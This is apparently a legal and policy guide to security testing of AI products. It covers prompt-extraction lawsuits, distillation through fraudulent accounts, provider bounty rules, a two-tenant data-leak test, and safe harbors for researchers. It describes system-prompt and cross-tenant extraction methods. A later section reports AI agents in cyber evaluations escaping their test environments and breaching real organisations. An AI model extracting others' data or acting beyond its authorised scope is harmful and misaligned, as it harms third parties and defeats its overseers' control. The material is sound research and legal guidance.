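Courts disagree about whether circumvention must also be connected to copyright infringement. Pathway relied on *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), in which the Federal Circuit required such a connection. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement for access controls in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). A user outside the Ninth Circuit who bypasses a real access control may therefore have an additional defence if they only read a public-domain text or make lawful use of a protected one.

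### The 2024 decision on AI research

Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt certain uses from the ban on circumvention, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Register recommended against it, and the Librarian accepted that advice.

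The Register thought the research was worthwhile but was not persuaded that section 1201 was holding it back. Researchers feared, for example, that a provider would close their accounts for breaking its terms, and an exemption from section 1201's ban on circumvention would not have changed those terms.

According to Pathway Medical's summary, the Register reasoned that adversarial prompts are technologically indistinguishable from ordinary ones and so do not qualify as circumvention. In the sentence quoted there, she wrote more narrowly that section 1201 "does not inhibit the research described by proponents" so far as they use adversarial prompting and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The Register was advising on a proposed exemption, so a court could disagree. Still, her view supports treating rewording a question differently from bypassing a password check.

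The researchers did not get the exemption, partly because the Office thought that much of their work didn't need one. But that opinion gives them less certainty than an exemption would have, and it does not cover a tester who gets past a login or decrypts a file to study a model.

The exemptions granted in 2024 run until October 2027. The Office has a shortened procedure for renewing existing exemptions, but AI researchers have none to renew. They would have to file a new petition and make their case again, with evidence that the ban itself stops specific research. Good records of projects abandoned on legal advice would help more than general complaints about uncertainty.

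### How the OpenEvidence cases ended

Doximity (2025), an American company with a large network for medical professionals, announced on 7 August 2025 that it had bought Pathway for $63 million. OpenEvidence had already sued Doximity in June. In October, OpenEvidence withdrew its case against Pathway "without prejudice", which left it free to raise the same allegations later. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue them in the Doximity case because that was more efficient. Gershenson and Pope observe that the Pathway case left the main trade secret questions unanswered.

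OpenEvidence's complaint against Doximity also alleged that a competitor had posed as a medical professional and tried to extract the system prompt. It accused Doximity of using the chatbot's answers to build a question-and-answer dataset and, according to Beck Reed Riden, of showing pharmaceutical executives poor answers obtained with misleading prompts. According to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*, Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the case in September 2025, saying that OpenEvidence was using the courts to stifle competition. Two months later, the rivals accused OpenEvidence of a campaign of harassment and defamation.

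OpenEvidence's third case, against Veracity Health in California, concerned access in breach of its terms of service. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that the companies told the court on 31 October 2025 that they had settled.

The Doximity case lasted another year. On 15 October 2026 OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the Massachusetts judge that they had agreed in principle to settle both the lawsuit and a counterclaim (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) described the dispute as settled five days later. A settlement binds the companies that sign it but sets no rule about who may ask a chatbot for its instructions.

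### The New York Times and its own articles

When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, it attached a hundred examples of GPT-4 output that closely matched its articles. OpenAI responded in February 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products. It said the *Times* had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results, had exploited a bug and had fed the model parts of the articles it wanted to recover. OpenAI also said the prompts were deceptive and violated its terms. The *Times* replied that it had only used the product to look for evidence of copying.

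The *Times* owned most of the text it recovered and was plainly entitled to read its own journalism. No access control blocked its account from the output. Section 1201 could not easily apply to the articles it owned, because circumvention means acting without the copyright owner's authority. OpenAI might have had a contract claim, but it would have found it hard to show a loss, since contract law does not usually compensate for the embarrassment of having a model's memorised text appear in a lawsuit.

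OpenAI's account of the prompting also mattered in the copyright case as evidence about the harm from the model's output. If an article appears only after thousands of attempts and with a long excerpt in the prompt, ordinary readers are unlikely to use ChatGPT as a substitute for a subscription. The account is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI copied the articles in training, because even a rare and difficult extraction can show that the text is in the model's weights. In 2025 the judge allowed the newspaper's main copyright claims to proceed.

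The *Times* used prompts to seek proof of what had happened to its own property, whereas OpenEvidence accused a rival of using them to seek the company's unpublished instructions. The prompting may look alike in a server log, but calling both "hacking" obscures the difference in purpose.

### Copying a model through its answers

The largest extraction disputes involve companies accused of training their own models on answers from a rival's model. In January 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its data in this way, a statement OpenEvidence cited in its complaint. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still distilling American models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through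 about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

These are the laboratories' own findings, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence. If Anthropic's figures are right, the average account exchanged fewer than 700 messages with the model, as a busy human user might. The provider would see the pattern only by comparing thousands of accounts.

As in the Pathway case, it helps to consider the accounts separately from the questions. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so anyone there who opened an account under a false name or location to get around that restriction deceived the company and bypassed a check on who could use the service. The questions might be ordinary requests to solve a programming problem. A licensed customer in Chicago could send the same questions under her own name and then train a competing model on the answers, which would break her contract without bypassing any access control.

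Breach of contract is the simplest claim in both cases, although a judgment is of little use if the developer can't enforce it abroad. Copyright is less promising because OpenAI's terms give users whatever rights it has in the answers, and US law recognises no copyright in text without a human author. OpenAI argues that copyright law permits it to train on published articles, while its contract prohibits others from training competing models on its answers. The two positions are legally compatible, though publishers may object to them.

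Trade secret law may help developers even when the information taken was publicly available. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million life insurance quotes from a website where anyone could request them for free. The Eleventh Circuit held that the database behind the quotes could still be a trade secret. It also held that copying enough of the database with a bot could be improper means, even if a person could lawfully have looked up any one quote by hand.

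A model developer could similarly argue that its individual answers are available but its model is not. The analogy is imperfect, because Compulife's competitor obtained actual entries from the database, while a company that distils a model obtains new text and uses it to train different weights. Distillation resembles reverse engineering, which the Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly permits. The developer's case is stronger if the company used fraudulent accounts, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. But the developer may have little more than its terms of service to rely on against an honest customer who asks a great many questions.

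## What testers may do from their own accounts

OpenEvidence and Anthropic both complained about accounts opened under false details and about the questions asked from them. A security tester can avoid the first complaint by using a test account, which she owns and uses only for testing. She is then using her own login, and she may read any files she puts there. Owning the account gives her no right to the provider's secrets or to other people's data, and she is still bound by the terms she accepted at sign-up.

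### Who can permit a test

Ana's employer pays for her work account and decides how staff may use it, so it is not a test account. To test the contract assistant, she needs accounts of her own and permission from every company whose systems she will test. These are the operator, the model's developer and perhaps a third company that owns the computers the assistant runs on.

Permission from one company does not cover another company's systems. Google warns that it can't authorise tests of Google-branded sites run by its vendors, or of applications that customers host on its cloud. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that other companies own or run, even those under an Anthropic web address. Microsoft's Copilot assistant uses OpenAI technology, and the *Copilot Bounty Program* tells researchers to report flaws in an OpenAI model to OpenAI.

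Permission to test may also override parts of the contract. OpenAI's bug bounty policy takes precedence over its other agreements where they conflict, but someone testing a Microsoft service is still bound by the terms under which she bought it. In 2024 Google described its bounty rules and its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI as complementary, because the policy has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. These policies don't help Ana test the contract assistant unless its operator also invites testing.

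### Microsoft's Rules of Engagement

Microsoft has a single set of rules, the Security Testing Rules of Engagement, for anyone who tests its online services. As of July 2026, the rules covered its AI services and applied to both outside researchers and customers testing their own resources. GitHub and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, have separate procedures.

Microsoft encourages testers to create test accounts or trial tenants and check whether one can reach another. They may try to break out of the shared containers where some Microsoft cloud services run customers' code, provided they stop as soon as they succeed. They may also try to "break out of AI system boundaries", which includes getting past restrictions in the system prompt. Testers must do all of this within a tenant or other assets they are authorised to use.

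A tester may try to get Copilot to reveal its system prompt in her own account, but she should not expect to be paid for it. The Copilot bounty normally excludes such attempts, and also excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker.

A tester may not access data belonging to Microsoft or its customers without explicit permission. Microsoft's examples include extracting training data, model weights, customer documents and configuration files. She may not use anyone else's credentials, even if they have leaked publicly. If she finds a flaw, she must report it immediately and do nothing with it beyond an initial proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real. Looking through internal files, collecting secrets or moving on to another machine would break that rule.

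### Forbidden to extract, but graded when reported

Microsoft appears to offer money for evidence that its own rules forbid testers to collect. It bans the extraction of training data, but its bug bar rates the reconstruction of a confidential training record as Important. The Copilot bounty pays $4,000 for a complete report of an Important flaw in the category "Inferential Information Disclosure", or $400 for an incomplete report.

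Part of the conflict disappears because the two documents have different purposes. Microsoft's staff use the bug bar to decide how urgently to treat a report, whatever the reporter did to produce it. Some reports will also result from accidents. If Copilot answers an innocent question with what looks like a private letter from its training data, the user can report the letter under Microsoft's procedure for accidental access.

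A deliberate extraction attempt is harder to fit within the rules. Microsoft forbids extraction and makes no exception for a first record, even though it allows an initial proof of concept. The tester could look for a public text instead, such as an old statute, which would harm nobody. But the bug bar rates public records Low and the Copilot bounty pays nothing for Low, so she would have to extract forbidden data to earn a reward.

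Testers could avoid the problem by planting data where possible. A customer who can fine-tune a model in her own tenant could train it on invented records, then see whether a second account she owns can recover them. But this tests only the customised model. She has no dependable way to plant a record in the training data of Copilot's main model, so before testing that model she would do better to ask Microsoft for explicit permission.

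The reward scale gives testers some incentive to go too far, because a complete report earns ten times as much as an incomplete one. Google's general bounty rules contain a similar tension. Google judges a report by the impact it demonstrates, but it also tells researchers to report a potential flaw as soon as they find it and promises to consider the maximum impact itself. Google says it routinely pays more for good reports from researchers who had not fully worked out the consequences, so a tester who trusts that assurance has little reason to keep exploring.

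### The rules at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The table covers Google's general rules as of February 2025, OpenAI's bounty policy as of November 2025 and Anthropic's policy of May 2026. Each company has other documents that may matter. According to SecurityWeek, Google's AI programme has its own rules page, and OpenAI's safety programme follows the rules of its security programme with several additions. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* mentions one of these additions. Anthropic has closed its separate disclosure programme and now directs reports to its bounty programme.

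| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose accounts | The tester's own | The tester's own, unless OpenAI authorises others; in the safety programme, any "victim" must be her own test account | No attack that would compromise an account she doesn't own |
| Identifying the tester | Google recommends an account used only for testing | No general rule | She must register with her HackerOne email address and put her HackerOne name in her requests |
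| Automation | Google discourages tools that generate very heavy traffic | No specific rule, but she must not disrupt systems | No tools that generate substantial traffic; she must validate findings from scanners or AI |
| When to stop | Report as soon as she discovers a potential flaw | Stop if the flaw exposes other people's data or confidential OpenAI data | Do only the minimum needed to prove that the flaw exists |
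| Other people's data | Never try to access it | Report at once and delete all copies | Keep none, and report any accidental access |

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other organisations. Anthropic says that the email address and the name help it investigate reports, and they should also help its staff tell a registered tester from an intruder. Microsoft asks testers to include "MSOBB" in the name of the account or tenant where possible. Its Copilot programme requires a personal account, but for Microsoft 365 Copilot it wanted a work or school account during a hacking event in February and March 2026.

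None of the companies specifies how much traffic is too much. Extraction research may need thousands of queries, and a tester can't know in advance whether a provider will consider that "substantial". OpenAI has no specific rule, but its terms of service prohibit programmatic extraction of data or output, and its bounty policy takes precedence only where the two are inconsistent. The lack of a rule in the bounty policy is probably not an inconsistency, so the prohibition probably still applies, and a tester who plans to send queries by script should ask first.

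Permission to look for flaws also does not always include permission to question the model. Anthropic's bounty covers flaws in infrastructure and code, and the company asks people to report jailbreaks to a separate email address. OpenAI likewise excludes the content of prompts and responses from its security bounty unless a tester can verify a further security effect on a service within scope. An answer that exposed one customer's file to another customer would qualify, but one that revealed a system prompt to a user usually would not.

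### The two-tenant test

Suppose the operator of the contract assistant invites testing on terms like these, and Ana wants to know whether one customer can obtain another's documents. She can find out without accessing anyone else's data.

1. She opens two tenants, North and South, giving her true details, and labels them as test tenants if the operator has a label.
2. In South she uploads a marker file, an invented contract containing twenty random letters and digits.
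3. She checks from South that the assistant can find the file. Otherwise a failure to find it from North would mean nothing.
4. From North she tries to get the assistant to produce the file, without ever typing the random string there.
5. If the string appears in North, she stops, records the time and the conversation, and reports it.

The string is there because a model could invent a plausible contract clause, and OpenAI excludes reports in which a model only pretends to disclose secrets. Twenty random letters and digits allow more than 10³¹ combinations, so the model is very unlikely to produce the right one by chance. Ana must not type the string into North, because the model could then repeat it from the conversation.

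The operator learns a great deal from a successful test, and nobody loses any privacy. Ana wrote the marker file, so she obtained only permitted information, but North's account should not have been able to fetch it. The boundary between tenants failed, and since the same code presumably separates every pair of tenants, real customers may be exposed as well. The test's main weakness is that both tenants belong to Ana. If the service deliberately links accounts with the same email address or payment card, North's account may have been given access to the file by design, so she should keep those details separate where she honestly can and mention any overlap in her report.

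She learns less from failing to extract the file than from succeeding. If some route leaks the file on 3% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is still about a 5% chance that 100 attempts would all fail, so she can report what she tried but can't certify that the boundary holds.

Stopping at the first success also makes a flaw harder to reproduce. Google's staff wrote in 2024 that when they couldn't repeat a result, they couldn't tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the flaw "just happens about once every hundred times". OpenAI wants issues in its safety programme to be consistently reproducible, and Ana would need repeated trials to show that.

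How far a tester may go depends on whose rules apply. OpenAI tells testers to stop if a test exposes other people's data or OpenAI's confidential data, so fetching her own marker file several times seems acceptable. Microsoft prohibits any use of a flaw beyond the initial proof, so she should fetch the file once, report how many attempts it took and leave the repetition to Microsoft's engineers.

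### Four variations on the test

**A real customer's file.** Ana asks for her marker file, and the assistant returns another firm's contract. She should stop, even though she hasn't found her own file. Her access so far is accidental, and Microsoft and OpenAI give nearly the same instructions for that case: stop, report it and delete the data. Microsoft also forbids her to share what she saw. Reporting before deleting makes sense, because the provider has to work out whose file it was. Microsoft asks Copilot researchers to include the conversation's ID, which should let its staff find the exchange without a copy from her.

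If Ana asked for the file again to make sure, the second request would be deliberate, and she would find it hard to argue in court that she had obtained the contract unintentionally.

**A colleague's file.** Ana now runs the test in her firm's tenant and tries to retrieve a colleague's salary. Her valid account doesn't permit this, since the tenant belongs to her employer and she knows the file is closed to her. Her employer could authorise the test, and could also put a marker file in the payroll folder so that nobody's real salary is at risk. If Ana retrieved the marker, the cause might be the firm's own settings. Microsoft generally pays nothing for flaws that result from a customer's configuration, so she would report this one first to the firm's IT department.

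Ana uses her manager's password to look for the marker file. Microsoft forbids testers from using anyone else's credentials, however they got them, and OpenAI limits her to her own accounts unless it authorises others. Her manager's consent doesn't exempt her from either rule. The test also wouldn't reveal a flaw, because the manager's account is supposed to have access to the manager's files.

**A new account after a ban.** The operator bans Ana, and she opens another account under a different name to finish the test. The marker file is still hers, but under *Power Ventures*, the Facebook case, the ban may have ended her authorization to use the service. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, finds similar reasoning in the district court's order against Perplexity. The appeals court later vacated that order on another ground.

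OpenAI accepts reports about ways of evading its bans. A researcher who isn't banned could ask OpenAI to restrict one of her test accounts and then study how well the restriction works. A researcher who has been banned is in a much weaker position, because her tests would evade a decision OpenAI made about her. She should appeal the ban or report what she has already found.

### Suspended accounts

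A tester can follow every rule and still lose her account. Google recommends a dedicated test account because it can't guarantee to restore an account it disables over testing. Someone who tests from her everyday account may also lose her email, although she can ask Google to restore it. Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt an attack in progress, even if it is part of a valid test, and to respond to anything that looks malicious, regardless of intent. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against good-faith testers, but it doesn't promise to keep their accounts open.

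The providers have a reasonable case for this, because a tester and a thief may send identical requests early in an attack, and a provider that waited to tell them apart would sometimes act too late. But an honest tester may lose access before she has finished her report, so she should keep her notes outside the account, leaving out any data she has to delete.

Providers may suspect people who don't think of themselves as testers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model with hidden reasoning, and within days it emailed warnings to some users who had asked about that reasoning. According to copies users posted, OpenAI accused them of circumventing safeguards and said they could lose access to the model if they committed further violations. At least one recipient worked professionally in AI security.

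People can now report leaks of hidden reasoning to OpenAI's safety programme, but they may not collect it at will. The security bounty requires testers to stop when a flaw exposes confidential OpenAI data, and that rule generally applies to the safety programme too. A tester who gathers a thousand leaked passages could still face suspension, and OpenAI could fairly argue that one was enough to report the leak.

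### Automated testers that leave their scope

Ana could also give the two-tenant test to an AI agent, which would try far more approaches than she could by hand. The agent would then decide when to stop, unless something else stopped it.

AI companies have themselves failed to keep tests within permitted systems. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations.

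Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard security test in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Anthropic ran the exercises with a partner, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the companies left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation.

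The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Even at that low rate, the failures are serious because each may be a break-in at a company that never agreed to a test. The count was also incomplete, because the AI agent Anthropic used to search the transcripts missed some runs that had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among the missed runs. It occurred in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

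Mexico Business News reports that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified the first three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the transcripts for months but took about a day to find once somebody looked. A tester who uses an agent should therefore read its logs after every run.

Telling an agent to stay in scope has the same weakness as telling a model to keep a secret, and the agent may also be wrong about where it is. Ana could instead set limits in separate code, giving the agent only the two test logins, blocking its connections to everything except the contract assistant, and capping the number of requests.

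Those limits would not keep the agent out of another customer's tenant, because all the tenants share a service and she is testing the boundary between them. A program that halts the agent when the marker string appears would also miss a stranger's contract. It would be safer to halt the agent whenever North's assistant returns a document that isn't on a list of North's files, and to have Ana decide what happens next. She would get more false alarms, but the agent couldn't read a second file unsupervised.

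If the agent breaks into somebody's system, Ana's legal position depends largely on what she knew and intended. The law firm Alston & Bird knew of no criminal case on autonomous hacking by an AI agent, but it forecasts how courts might treat three situations. If she told the agent to break in, courts would treat her much as if she had used any other tool. If she gave it a vague goal, a court might ask whether the break-in was foreseeable and whether she deliberately avoided finding out how the agent worked. Intent would be hardest to prove if the agent had a defined scope and left it in a way that nobody anticipated, although ignoring warnings or granting excessive permissions would count against her.

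Surprise is a weaker excuse since the disclosures of July 2026. A recent California law also generally prevents defendants in civil cases from escaping liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously. Alston & Bird advise companies to keep records of an agent's permissions and prompts, and of the authorization for each test. For Ana, those records would include the operator's permission, the list of North's files and the log showing when the agent stopped.

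## Good-faith research and safe harbors

Ana's records show what she and her agent did, but somebody still has to decide whether it was good-faith research. Good-faith research is testing that aims to find and fix flaws and takes care to avoid harm. A safe harbor is a promise or legal rule that protects such research from legal action. In the United States, federal prosecutors and some companies have published such promises. Some other countries protect good-faith research by statute.

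### The Justice Department's definition

Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the research meets three conditions. The instruction is in a section of the department's manual for prosecutors titled *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*.

1. The researcher accesses a computer "solely" to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith.
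2. She works in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
3. She uses what she learns primarily to improve the security or safety of that class of devices or online services, or of the people who use them.

The department took this wording from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights. Ana's two-tenant test fits it easily, because she put nobody else's data at risk and reported the fault to the company that could fix it.

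The word "solely" could cause trouble for a tester with several motives, such as Ana, who might also want a bounty, a publication or a better job. According to the law firm WSGR, the word appears to leave prosecutors free to charge research that they think had an ulterior purpose. The policy's example of bad faith is looking for flaws in order to extort the owner. When the Department of Justice announced the policy, it said that calling such conduct research was "not a free pass". Accepting an advertised reward is very different from extortion, so a bounty probably wouldn't disqualify Ana, but the policy doesn't settle the point.

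### Areas, refusals and letters

For many extraction tests, the department's general limits on charges matter more than its exception for research. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as files or user accounts, and the defendant knowingly entered an area that was closed to her in all circumstances. *Van Buren* left open whether a contract can close an area. The department's position is that it generally cannot, with a narrow exception for contracts and policies that bar a person from particular files in all circumstances.

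The boundary between two tenants is clearly a division of this kind. The department's examples of chargeable cases include a user who is allowed to open only her own account on a shared service but opens someone else's. A system prompt is different, because no code reserves it for other accounts. If Ana used her own account to get the assistant to reveal the operator's instructions, a federal charge against her would be weak, even if she acted out of curiosity rather than for research.

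A refusal could still be evidence against her in another case. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made her access unauthorized, and they may point to technology meant to keep her out, "however unsuccessfully". If the assistant refused three times to open a colleague's salary file because it was restricted, and then opened it, the refusals would help show that she knew the file was restricted. But something other than the refusals would have to make the file off limits to her.

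Under the policy, a person who breaks a website's terms, for instance by using a pseudonym, doesn't automatically lose her authorization. She loses it if the owner expressly revokes it in a message that she receives and understands. If a tester continued after such a message, only the research exception would protect her from a federal charge.

### What the policy leaves exposed

The policy, last updated in May 2022, was still in the Justice Department's manual in May 2026. The press release that announced it now carries a warning that archived material may be outdated, but prosecutors follow the manual. The executive order of June 2026 told them to prioritize cases of illegal access with AI, which they can do while still declining cases against good-faith researchers.

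The policy is internal guidance that creates no rights, so the department can change it at any time and a defendant can't enforce it in court. A defendant's protection is that prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before they bring charges. If that section recommends against a charge of exceeding authorized access, prosecutors need approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office to bring it.

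The policy doesn't bind anyone outside the department. Jenner & Block, another law firm, notes that it has no effect on civil claims under the Act or on state criminal laws. An AI company can therefore still sue a researcher whom federal prosecutors would not charge. WSGR thinks the policy may make such suits slightly easier, because a decision not to prosecute research implies that the Act covers it. Researchers did risk prosecution before 2022. WSGR describes a case from 2000 in which the department charged someone who had found a flaw in an email system and reported it to the provider. The department dropped the charges only after the defendant appealed.

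AI testing raises a further problem, because the definition covers only a "security flaw or vulnerability". In its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024), HackerOne asked the department to also protect AI red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. That October, HackerOne (2024) praised the department for supporting the extension of good-faith protections to AI research, but the charging policy did not change. HackerOne (2025) told the White House science office that people who test for toxic content and other non-security harms still faced legal risk.

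Most extraction tests are closer to traditional security work, since a leak of private data is an ordinary security problem. The difficult cases are leaks that the provider doesn't count as flaws. Microsoft no longer treats extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, so someone who extracts one from Copilot might struggle to show that she was looking for a vulnerability. Her practical risk is small, because Microsoft's testing rules allow the attempt. At a company without such rules, the tester would have to argue that a leaked prompt is a security flaw even when the company says it isn't.

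### Seven developers in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. It found that the terms of at least six prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests, and that existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by several of the same researchers, concluded that none of the seven offered comprehensive protection.

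The evidence that these terms deterred research is weaker. Longpre et al. relied on their own experience and informal conversations with colleagues. They knew of account suspensions at four of the companies during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who were too worried to start, so they could be understating the problem. They also have an interest in winning protection for their own field, which could lead them to overstate it.

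"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed two voluntary commitments for companies. Under the first, a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, give up claims under section 1201 and waive any terms that prohibit the work. In return, researchers would stay within scope, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The protection would cover tests for any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, so it would be much wider than the Justice Department's exception.

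A promise not to sue doesn't stop a company from suspending a researcher's account, so "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" also proposes a technical safe harbor. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, give them access through the institution's own API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, a company could review suspensions through a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers, and restore the accounts of researchers it had wrongly penalised.

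Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that a company should not have sole discretion to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that power at the time. Under such a policy, a company with an embarrassing flaw would judge the person who found it, and the researcher would learn only after doing the work whether the company's promise covered her.

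Developers have since made some of the proposed changes. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found its scope ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. OpenAI's newer Safety Bug Bounty still excludes ordinary jailbreaks. In January 2026, CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that Anthropic's disclosure policy still defined good faith as testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability.

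### HackerOne's statement, clause by clause

HackerOne (2026) launched its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* on 20 January 2026 as a standard safe harbor for companies that run their testing programmes on its platform. HackerOne says the statement aligns with recommendations including *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on how outsiders should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. The statement is less than a page long, and small differences in wording matter.

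The definition of good-faith AI research covers "using" an AI system as well as accessing a computer, and the research may target a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The definition no longer contains the word "solely". A tester who extracts a system prompt would therefore have a good claim to protection even if the company doesn't regard the leak as a vulnerability. She must still try to avoid harm and use what she learns primarily for security or safety.

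A company that adopts the safe harbor waives, "on a limited basis", any of its terms that would interfere with good-faith research. If its terms prohibit adversarial prompting, a researcher may still use adversarial prompts for the test without breaking the contract. The waiver doesn't cover other uses of the same account, and each company still decides which systems its programme covers.

The company promises not to take legal action against the researcher or report her, even if she bypasses technological measures that protect the AI system in scope. This gives her some of the certainty about section 1201 that the Copyright Office declined to provide in 2024. The promise also covers a researcher who defeats a real permission check in good faith, because it doesn't distinguish between a refusal and an access control. But the company doesn't promise to keep the researcher's account open, so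 the statement has no equivalent of the technical safe harbor.

A company can't stop prosecutors from bringing charges, and Longpre and colleagues describe company safe harbors as protection against civil liability only. A safe harbor may still help in a criminal case, because it declares good-faith research authorized. Under the Justice Department's policy, prosecutors don't charge a defendant with access without authorization if someone with the power to authorize that access had done so.

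The commitments apply only to research that the tester reports to the company while the programme is active. Someone who tests for a week and finds nothing would still be wise to send a short account of her tests, since the server logs will show dozens of strange requests that the commitments won't otherwise cover.

**Excluded conduct.** Three kinds of conduct "may be inconsistent" with good faith:

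- withholding findings unless the company pays
- "unnecessary damage to systems or exfiltration of sensitive data"
- reverse engineering, training or otherwise duplicating an AI system to create a competing product

It isn't clear whether "unnecessary" also applies to exfiltration. If it does, a tester might be allowed to extract one sensitive record when she has no other way to prove a flaw. Otherwise, she could lose the protection by deliberately extracting even one record. Ana avoids the question by using a marker file. If a stranger's contract appears by accident and she stops, reports it and deletes it, she has a strong argument that she exfiltrated nothing. Saving fifty contracts to show how serious the flaw is would be much harder to defend.

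The exclusion for copying depends on purpose. A researcher could train a small copy on a model's answers to measure how easily the model's abilities can be extracted, then report the result and delete the copy. The statement would not cover a company that trained a commercial rival on the same answers, even if it also sent in a helpful report.

**Third parties.** The statement covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the operator of Ana's contract assistant adopted it, it would not bind the developer of the underlying model or a customer whose contract turned up in her test. The operator would only have to take steps, if she asked, to make it known that she had acted in good faith.

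HackerOne applies its older safe harbor for traditional security research to new programmes by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Once a company has adopted the AI version, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off. Neither HackerOne's launch announcement nor CyberScoop's report names a company that had adopted it. The announcement mentions Anthropic only as a HackerOne customer. A badge on a programme's page shows whether it has adopted the AI version, so testers should check for one before relying on its protections.

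### Who decides what good faith means

HackerOne's statement doesn't specify who decides whether research was in good faith. In its guidance, HackerOne advises companies not to decide this alone, but to try to agree with the researcher and, if that fails, look to common standards and best practice. It also advises them not to withdraw the protection retroactively when a disagreement arises later. This advice is sensible, but it isn't part of the statement that the researcher would show to a judge.

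GitHub reserves the "sole right" to decide whether someone broke its bounty rules accidentally or in good faith. It treats research that follows the rules as authorized, so this power matters mainly when testers break the rules. That is also when they most need to know how GitHub will treat them. To reduce the uncertainty, GitHub invites testers to ask questions beforehand and counts doing so heavily in their favour.

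GitHub offers testers more protection from third parties than HackerOne's standard text does. If a report affects another company's service, GitHub won't pass on the report's contents, even with the tester's name removed, until that company has promised in writing not to sue or contact the police over it. A similar clause could help testers of AI products, since one flaw often involves both an operator and a model developer.

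A company can also keep control through how it defines good faith. IBM (2025) requires researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM", while the Justice Department's definition mentions only individuals and the public. Under IBM's definition, an accurate but critical paper could fail the test if it harmed the company's reputation. IBM also defines how long researchers must wait before publishing, and recommends at least 30 days after a fix is public.

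| Source of protection | Who judges good faith | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Federal prosecutors | Civil suits and state prosecutions |
| Longpre and colleagues' legal safe harbor | Not the company alone; a court if the dispute gets that far | Criminal liability |
| HackerOne's AI statement | Not specified; HackerOne's guidance favours agreement, then common standards | Account suspensions and third parties |
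| GitHub's policy | GitHub, if the tester has broken its rules | Legal action by third parties |

### Protection by statute

A legislature can protect researchers even when companies don't volunteer to. Portugal did this with a decree published on 4 December 2025, which took effect on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* explains that the decree exempts some acts that would otherwise be crimes, provided they help to identify vulnerabilities or contribute to cybersecurity. HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* adds that the exemption can apply even without explicit permission, but the researcher must act only to find vulnerabilities and must use proportionate methods.

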